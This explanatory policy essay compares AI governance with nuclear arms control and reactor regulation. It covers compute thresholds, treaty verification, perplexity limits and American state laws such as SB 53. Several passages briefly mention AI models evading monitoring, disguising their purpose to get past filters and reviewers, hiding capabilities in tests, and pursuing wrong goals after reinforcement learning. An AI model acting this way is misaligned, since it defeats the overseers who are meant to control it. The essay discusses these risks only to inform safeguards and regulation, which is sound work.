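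These plans need something to control in place of uranium, and most use compute. In 2024 Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical, countable objects that very few companies can make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which opposes the comparison, reports that Nvidia dominates chip design, that TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and that TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

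According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues borrowed the logic of controlling an input but pointed out where the comparison between chips and uranium fails. Chips do not emit radiation. Also, a thief who takes a finished model's weights, the numbers set by training, can make as many copies as they like, which is not possible with a stolen warhead.

### Could inspectors check a training run?

Mauricio Baker studied how inspectors verified nuclear agreements and concluded in 2023 that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early. Starting early matters because nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their tools.

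One of those tools let inspectors tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a device to measure neutrons from the warheads without opening the missile. Under the same treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, and their Soviet and then Russian counterparts lived beside one in Utah.

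Yonadav Shavit proposed a comparable method for AI in 2023. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer had secretly trained a larger model, its chips would hold fingerprints that did not match the record. The method needs chips that can save fingerprints securely, and it would not cover unregistered chips.

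Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful about AI verification because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against an objective standard, while no comparable test can show that an AI system will cause harm. Their doubt is compatible with Baker's conclusion, because inspectors might be able to measure how much computing went into a model long before anyone could measure how dangerous it was.

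The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most restrictive plan in November 2025. Its draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and halt work on superintelligence until people could develop it safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used model from 2022, would have to be kept where inspectors could monitor it. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold, so a group small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to matter much.

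The draft treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier, because a limit on chips alone would not last.

### How many chips does it take?

California's 2025 law begins to treat a model as one of the most advanced when its training run reaches 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, enough to fill a large data centre, which satellites can see.

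Now suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, the developer can train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power, or about 3,200 chips.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 40 |

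All the inputs here are illustrative. Ho and Whitfill used the same threefold annual rate for language models, but it may not continue. If much of the progress helps mainly very large training runs, a small secret project would gain less than the table suggests. Faster chips would have the opposite effect.

The amount of plutonium in a bomb has fallen much less, from about 6 kg in 1945 to perhaps 4 kg. If bomb designers had improved as fast as the developers in this example, a bomb would have needed about 700 grams by 1947 and 8 grams by 1951. By the time the IAEA opened in 1957, counting plutonium would have been useless.

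A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up with improving methods, but within several years it would have to cover groups of chips that an ordinary company or university might own. The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this by slowing the improvement. Inspectors would find the ban much harder to enforce than the threshold, because they would have to know what researchers were thinking about as well as where the chips were.

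Panda sees a deeper problem with using compute as a measure. The IAEA knew from physics roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb before anyone tried to divert any. But nobody can calculate in advance how much compute makes an AI system dangerous, because the answer also depends on data, training methods and model design. A limit on chips is therefore a way to gain some years, and its value depends on whether people use those years to learn how to make AI safe.

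### Models that have already spread

By the time governments agree on a limit, many capable models will be beyond their control. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Klyman and Piliero point out that removing its safeguards with some extra training is cheap and easy. OpenAI expects open models to "increasingly approach today's frontier", so an ability that seems alarming in one company's laboratory may soon be available everywhere.

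Distillation makes it easier to catch up. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, which costs far less than building the same skills from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that distillation was only one reason for their progress. Nuclear inspectors don't face a similar problem, because a country cannot copy another country's plutonium.

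AI Frontiers concludes that a system like the one for nuclear material cannot work for AI. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, but AI is useful in proportion to how good it is. If a slightly outdated model can do most military and business tasks, controlling the newest models prevents very little. Smugglers have also evaded chip controls, reportedly on a large scale into China.

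This argument is strong if the main danger is that many people will misuse models about as good as today's, but much weaker if it is a superintelligence that nobody has built yet. Open-weight developers need thousands of chips to train a new model, so a limit on large training runs would apply to them too. Distillation mostly helps followers catch up with a leader, and if the leaders stopped, followers would have less to copy. Smuggled chips are a serious problem for a country trying to stay ahead of a rival, but less serious for two countries that both want a limit and let inspectors into their data centres. A treaty between them could not recall the models people have already downloaded, but it might prevent much more dangerous ones.

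Private ownership is easier to deal with than critics suggest. IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned power stations in Japan, because the Japanese government has agreed to inspections and requires the companies to accept them. Governments could make AI companies accept inspections too, although they would first need the legal powers. A later article from AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. These auditors would learn more trade secrets than the inspectors at Votkinsk, who mainly checked what left the factory, so each country would need a way to stop them from passing on what they saw.

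The most serious obstacle is that governments still disagree about the danger. The Federation of American Scientists reported that more than 60 specialists who met in Washington in February 2026 doubted that anyone could create a full AI equivalent of the nuclear system. They thought voluntary commitments and regular meetings between experts were a more realistic start. People inside the companies have become more worried since then. In July more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The White House nevertheless chose a voluntary accord in September.

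Governments would have to agree on what to limit in AI, but they may not have to agree on why it is dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe found that people supported international nuclear control in the 1940s for different reasons, and that it probably needed the support of officials who cared mainly about national power. China might accept a limit on AI because it feared American dominance, and the United States because it feared losing control of its own AI systems.

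### The argument over perplexity

On 23 November 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed using perplexity as part of a new basis for limits on AI. Companies would agree on the limits and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. In real text, the probability p varies from word to word, so researchers average −ln p to get the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model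 learns from a huge amount of text.

A week later, Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

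Limiting perplexity has an advantage over limiting chips, because perplexity improves whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better method. A limit on perplexity would not become less effective as the number of chips in the example fell from 29,000 to 3,200. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point, observing that much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from more efficient use of compute.

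Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he thought perplexity had three drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised these drawbacks.

His main objection was that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

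Kaplan also thought companies could cheat by changing their training so that a model's loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a developer training a model on text without the letter Z. The model would be terrible at predicting ordinary text that contained a Z but could still be extremely capable.

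A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that badly designed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with the same perplexity that were released at different times. Their abilities improved 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov was not sure that the result would apply to closed models. If it does, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit did not cover.

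Half speed would still be very valuable to people who need time for safety research. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and could be part of a larger system. They also noted Pachocki's own warning that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, misses progress outside pretraining and does not correspond to particular dangers.

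That last weakness matters most for the comparison with plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is roughly enough for one bomb, but a perplexity limit, though precise, would not correspond to any agreed set of abilities. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, as METR's study of Anthropic showed for the last one.

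| What to count | Its advantage | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspectors can find large data centres | Better methods make each chip count for more |
| Perplexity | Improves with better methods as well as more chips | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Ability in tests | Closest to what a model can do | Known only after training, and a model might hide what it can do |
| Speed-up of AI research | Warns of a runaway loop | Outsiders need access to company secrets |

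A workable agreement would probably combine several measures, because the things that are easiest to count reveal the least about danger. Inspectors could count chips to find the projects that matter, then test the models and monitor how companies use them. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that how much of the development work AI does, and whether monitoring is improving, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

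### Slow harms that inspectors would miss

IAEA inspectors are responsible for checking whether anyone has diverted nuclear material, not whether uranium miners are getting lung cancer. A similar agency for AI would watch the largest training runs. It could truthfully report that everyone was obeying the rules even as companies and governments handed more and more decisions to permitted models.

Even the strictest proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would keep current AI applications available, and firms have barely begun to reorganise their work around them. People could still lose jobs and political influence, though probably more slowly, because the models would improve less quickly. That extra time might be the treaty's greatest benefit for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, but only if voters and governments used it to protect people's influence.

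"Chips for Peace" could even speed up the process. Sharing AI with poorer countries would bring them better medicine and education, and refusing would be hard to justify. It would also bring automation to countries where workers have few protections and governments already use surveillance against their critics. Under a treaty based on counting chips, the same rules would apply to a hospital and a secret police force if their data centres were the same size.

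International control can also concentrate power, as a single secret national project would. If governments revived the consultants' 1946 idea and gave one authority a monopoly over the most advanced AI, that authority would not depend on any country's workers or taxpayers. Even a looser club of leading states would risk permanently dividing the world into countries that have advanced AI and countries that have to ask for it. Hatz notes that people have also criticized the nuclear system for this kind of division.

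Fujimoto and Benz include gradual disempowerment among the risks of military AI that they think arms control should address, though they say today's arms control is not ready for it. Armies may be the best place to start. Two governments could promise that people would keep making certain decisions, such as whether to fire, and let each other observe exercises. A similar rule for an economy would be much harder to write, because people would disagree about which decisions matter.

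A different kind of information would help there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the companies use their compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. Governments could collect similar figures for banks, courts, ministries and armies, as Kulveit and colleagues suggested for the economy. The International Monetary Fund would be a more useful model for that work than the IAEA. It reviews the economies of most of its members every year and publishes its findings. Its economists look for worrying trends and do not need to catch anyone breaking a rule.

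## How has the comparison shaped safety rules within countries?

Governments can regulate domestic AI companies without waiting for a treaty. The reactor is a more useful model for this than the bomb, because private companies run most US power reactors under rules meant to keep the reactors working safely for decades.

### What reactor regulation offers

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can operate a reactor. The NRC also posts inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. Sam Altman proposed something similar for AI in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

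By September 2026 OpenAI had partly returned to supporting licensing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted independent assessments, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Such a gate would work like a licence only if a regulator could use it to block deployment.

Reactor regulation also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its plant is safe enough. Hatz reports that Wasil and colleagues (2024) would apply this rule to AI under the name "affirmative safety". A developer would have to show that certain risks were below levels set in advance.

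Nuclear engineers make that case by estimating how often each part fails. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both will happen together about once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up thousands of such sequences, and American regulators compare the total with a benchmark of one badly damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. By 2024 the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had wrecked five cores, or one every 4,000 years. That record is not reassuring, but it is only a rough check on such estimates because most of the world's reactors never had to meet the American benchmark.

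Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the failures are independent. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. AI safeguards could easily fail together too. A model that disguises its purpose well enough to get past an automatic filter may get past a human reviewer for the same reason. Nobody has failure statistics for these safeguards comparable to those for pipes and pumps, so for now a developer could offer only arguments and test results, and a regulator would have to judge how convincing they were.

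Judge and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz also reviewed, want a single outside body with deep technical expertise to monitor AI systems from development to use. Where possible, it would require formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Other researchers in the review would let private firms audit a company's governance and security but have public officials test its models.

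Ortega (2025) looked at how reactor operators and airlines report incidents, and recommended that AI developers decide in advance which events to report. The Three Mile Island accident shows why small incidents matter. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the mistake in time, and nobody was hurt. An engineer at the firm that had designed the reactor urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached them. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

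Cristian Trout argued in 2024 for a liability system for AI catastrophes similar to the one for American nuclear plants. Each plant carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the companies owe nothing beyond that. Under Trout's proposal, AI developers would have to pay for damage up to a limit even if nobody proved negligence. They would also have to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to study the risks.

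The cap on liability is a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it. Compensation for Fukushima has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American cap. But sharing losses also gives each company a reason to watch the others. American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants within a year of Three Mile Island, partly because they had seen that one bad operator could ruin them all.

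### What the states have adopted

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most advanced AI that rely more on disclosure than on prior approval. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had passed no equivalent by September 2026. That month, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) quoted an OpenAI executive as saying that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

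California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers must register with the state by that date. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027.

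| Reactor practice | Who proposed it for AI | What the states have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A licence before operation | Altman in 2023 | Registration in New York, but no licences |
| The company shows that risk is low enough | Wasil and colleagues | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Ortega | Reports mostly of harm that has already happened |
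| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Trout | Fines, but no special liability or insurance |

New York initially came closest to the reactor model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators first passed it, barred a company from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law drops that ban but creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that is "funded by fees on developers themselves", much as reactor owners' fees fund most of the NRC's work.

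Revisions to the state bills also removed near misses. New York's first version covered any incident in which a model acted without a user's request, if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. California's legislators removed several kinds of incident that caused no harm from their bill before passing it, and New York then copied most of California's wording.

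The duty to report is slightly wider than press accounts of the July attack suggested. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a company to report a loss of control that injures even one person. The company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. But a rule based mainly on injuries would not have covered Davis-Besse, the incident whose lessons could have prevented Three Mile Island.

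### Did regulation stall nuclear power?

Some people conclude from the history of nuclear reactors that governments should regulate AI as little as possible. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that holding back civilian nuclear power through excessive precaution may have been Western society's worst mistake in his lifetime. He also thought slowing down AI would cause deaths.

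Adjusted for inflation, American reactors finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much as those finished in the early 1970s. The NRC kept changing its rules during those years, especially after Three Mile Island, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. But regulation was only one cause. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, though some of that supervision may have been a response to regulation. Utilities had also started cancelling reactors years before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive.

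The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are a useful test because the NRC had approved their design before it licensed them in 2012. They were still about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and their designer went bankrupt during construction. South Korea, which built many similar reactors one after another, reported falling costs. But the figures came from a state-owned company, and in 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

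Rules that kept changing probably made American reactors a good deal more expensive, but they would hurt an AI company less, since it would have no concrete structures to rebuild. A two-month wait for approval would delay each new model, but companies could still release as many per year, which would limit the damage. The delay would hurt much more if foreign rivals did not have to wait, or if a review took longer than a model stayed competitive.

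The American Enterprise Institute recommends starting with transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good objection to a rulebook that specifies how to build a model, but a weaker one to affirmative safety, which sets an acceptable level of risk and lets the company choose how to meet it.

Andreessen's argument also draws attention to a slow harm, because countries that build fewer reactors often burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people gradually. Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that Germany's decision to close its reactors had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution. If the image of an explosion hides slow harms, it can also hide those caused by caution, such as the deaths of patients when an AI-designed drug arrives late.

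### What the law counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by three conditions. A model must foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise "from a single incident". In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
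- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act uses the same definition. The phrase "single incident" appears in the version introduced in January 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and in the signed law as quoted in Wiley's alert.

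The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. Developers who sign it must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large numbers of people, or important decision-makers, believe and do. They must also consider other dangers to society, such as risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power. The code lists speed and compounding harm among the features that make a risk more serious. It could therefore cover a gradual loss of human influence, but only if a company decided to look for it.

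The companies' own policies mostly resemble the American laws. In 2025 Anthropic's policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's policy covered both, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. OpenAI's policy tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when OpenAI removed that category and said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

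OpenAI was unusually open in its 2025 policy about how it chose which risks to cover. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion allows for a slow harm that nobody could reverse, but the measurability criterion would exclude many slow harms, since people may not know how to measure a loss of influence until it has happened.

| Rule | Does it require a sudden event? | Gradual harms it might catch |
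|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, a single incident | Almost none |
| EU code of practice | No | Mass manipulation; threats to democracy, if a company identifies them |
| Anthropic's policy | No | AI taking over the company's own research |
| OpenAI's policy | Only if people could repair the harm | Irreversible harm, if measurable |
| Google DeepMind's policy | No | Manipulation over many conversations; automation of AI research |

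### Two billion dollars, lost in different ways

Suppose that AI agents, with no human supervising them, steal $2 billion from a bank in one attack. The risk of such an attack is catastrophic under California's SB 53, because the law covers this kind of theft and the loss is twice its threshold. Suppose instead that agents running on the same model steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses. The total is the same, but each theft is one five-thousandth of the threshold.

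The answer depends on the version of the law. In July 2025, California's bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The first version of New York's bill had no such limit and referred only to at least $1 billion in damages that a developer's model caused or materially enabled.

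| How the $2 billion is lost | SB 53 as passed, and the final RAISE Act | SB 53 in July 2025 | The first RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Critical harm |
| 10,000 thefts in one campaign | Only if a court treats the campaign as one incident | Catastrophic | Probably critical harm |
| 10,000 unconnected thefts | No | No | Probably critical harm |
| 10,000 lawful losses, such as from bad advice | No | No | No |

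Deleting "single incident" would therefore make the law cover thefts again, but not lawful harm. Gradual disempowerment would mostly consist of things companies and governments are allowed to do, such as replacing workers, and it might even increase the value of property. The list of crimes and weapons is a bigger obstacle to covering this kind of harm than the single-incident requirement.

Lawmakers have a reasonable case for treating one huge loss differently from many small ones. If a model were used a million times in a year, and each use had an independent 1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, the total would be within about 2% of $2 billion in most years. An insurer could set a price for that, and the police and civil courts already know how to deal with a $200,000 theft. A 10% yearly chance of losing $20 billion has the same average cost, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years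 and could go bankrupt in the others.

This reasoning assumes that the small losses are unrelated. But copies of a model share the same flaws, so an update that makes one copy easier to trick does the same to all of them. Spreading the loss across more people would also make the courts a weaker check. A business might sue over $200,000, but if ten million people lost $200 each, hardly any of them would sue.

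### Where the single incident came from

There is some evidence that nuclear thinking influenced California's law. SB 53 implemented the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. In its March 2025 draft, the group argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. In the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described their approach as "trust but verify", the Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* emphasised the group's warnings about weapons of mass destruction.

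But the group also studied tobacco and oil companies, which knew for decades about harms that built up slowly. It used these examples to argue that AI companies should have to disclose what they know, which suggests that the bomb was not the only comparison it had in mind. The law included a disclosure requirement but applied it to sudden disasters.

The drafting history fits a more ordinary explanation, that a single incident is easier to prove, measure and blame on a particular company. Legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53 between July and September 2025. The Assembly committee wrote that they had narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns", including by refining its definitions and dropping independent audits. But the committee didn't explain the removal of that phrase in its analysis, and not every change favoured the companies, since the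 number of deaths and injuries required fell from more than 100 to more than 50.

The history is clearer in New York, where the first version of the bill allowed separate harms to be added together. If another person had directly inflicted a harm, it counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the harm was foreseeable, and the developer could have prevented it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* highlighted the requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. So legislators limited which harms a company had to answer for without using a single-incident rule.

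New York then copied its single-incident rule from California. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the sponsors kept what they could of their bill. A sponsor quoted by the New York State Senate used the language of consumer safety, comparing the bill to the safeguards people expect for any "potentially dangerous product".

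Insurers use similar rules for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. In the United States, the insurance industry's standard list of catastrophes includes a storm or fire only if that one event causes at least $25 million in insured losses. Nuclear imagery may have encouraged legislators to write laws about catastrophe, and it probably made weapons an obvious thing for those laws to cover. But there is little evidence that it led legislators to put "single incident" in the definition, and industry pressure and legal convenience explain the wording better.

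### Counting harms that add up

Other laws already deal with some smaller harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination and consumer protection. These laws help a person whom a hiring program has unfairly rejected, but they do not measure the effects of moving thousands of fair and lawful decisions from people to machines.

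Reactor regulation has a rule for harm that accumulates, though proposals for AI rarely mention it. Workers exposed to significant radiation at American plants wear badges that measure it, and their employers must record each person's total and normally keep it below 50 millisieverts a year. One day's dose may be harmless, so the rule limits the yearly total. A similar rule for AI could require developers to report the yearly total of known losses involving their models, however small each one was. In the earlier example, regulators would see a total of $2 billion instead of 10,000 separate thefts. Tracing losses to a model would be much harder than reading a badge, particularly for open-weight models that run on other people's computers.

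The new laws give state agencies different scope to propose counting losses together. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but its instructions do not mention the definition of catastrophe. New York's office would have to publish an annual report starting in 2028 and could recommend any change to the law, including this one.

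A few officials have started by counting jobs, which are easier to count than influence. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor every quarter. New York State had already added a box to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025 for employers to tick if automation was a cause, but none did in the first few months. Employers may have had other reasons for the layoffs, or they may not have wanted to admit that automation was one.

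Drug regulators face the same difficulty and compare groups of people rather than rely on explanations of single cases. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but a heart attack in someone taking it looked like any other. Researchers found the danger by comparing people who took the drug with people who did not. Labour departments could likewise compare employment and pay in firms that adopt AI quickly with those in similar firms that adopt it slowly, without asking employers why a particular person lost a job.
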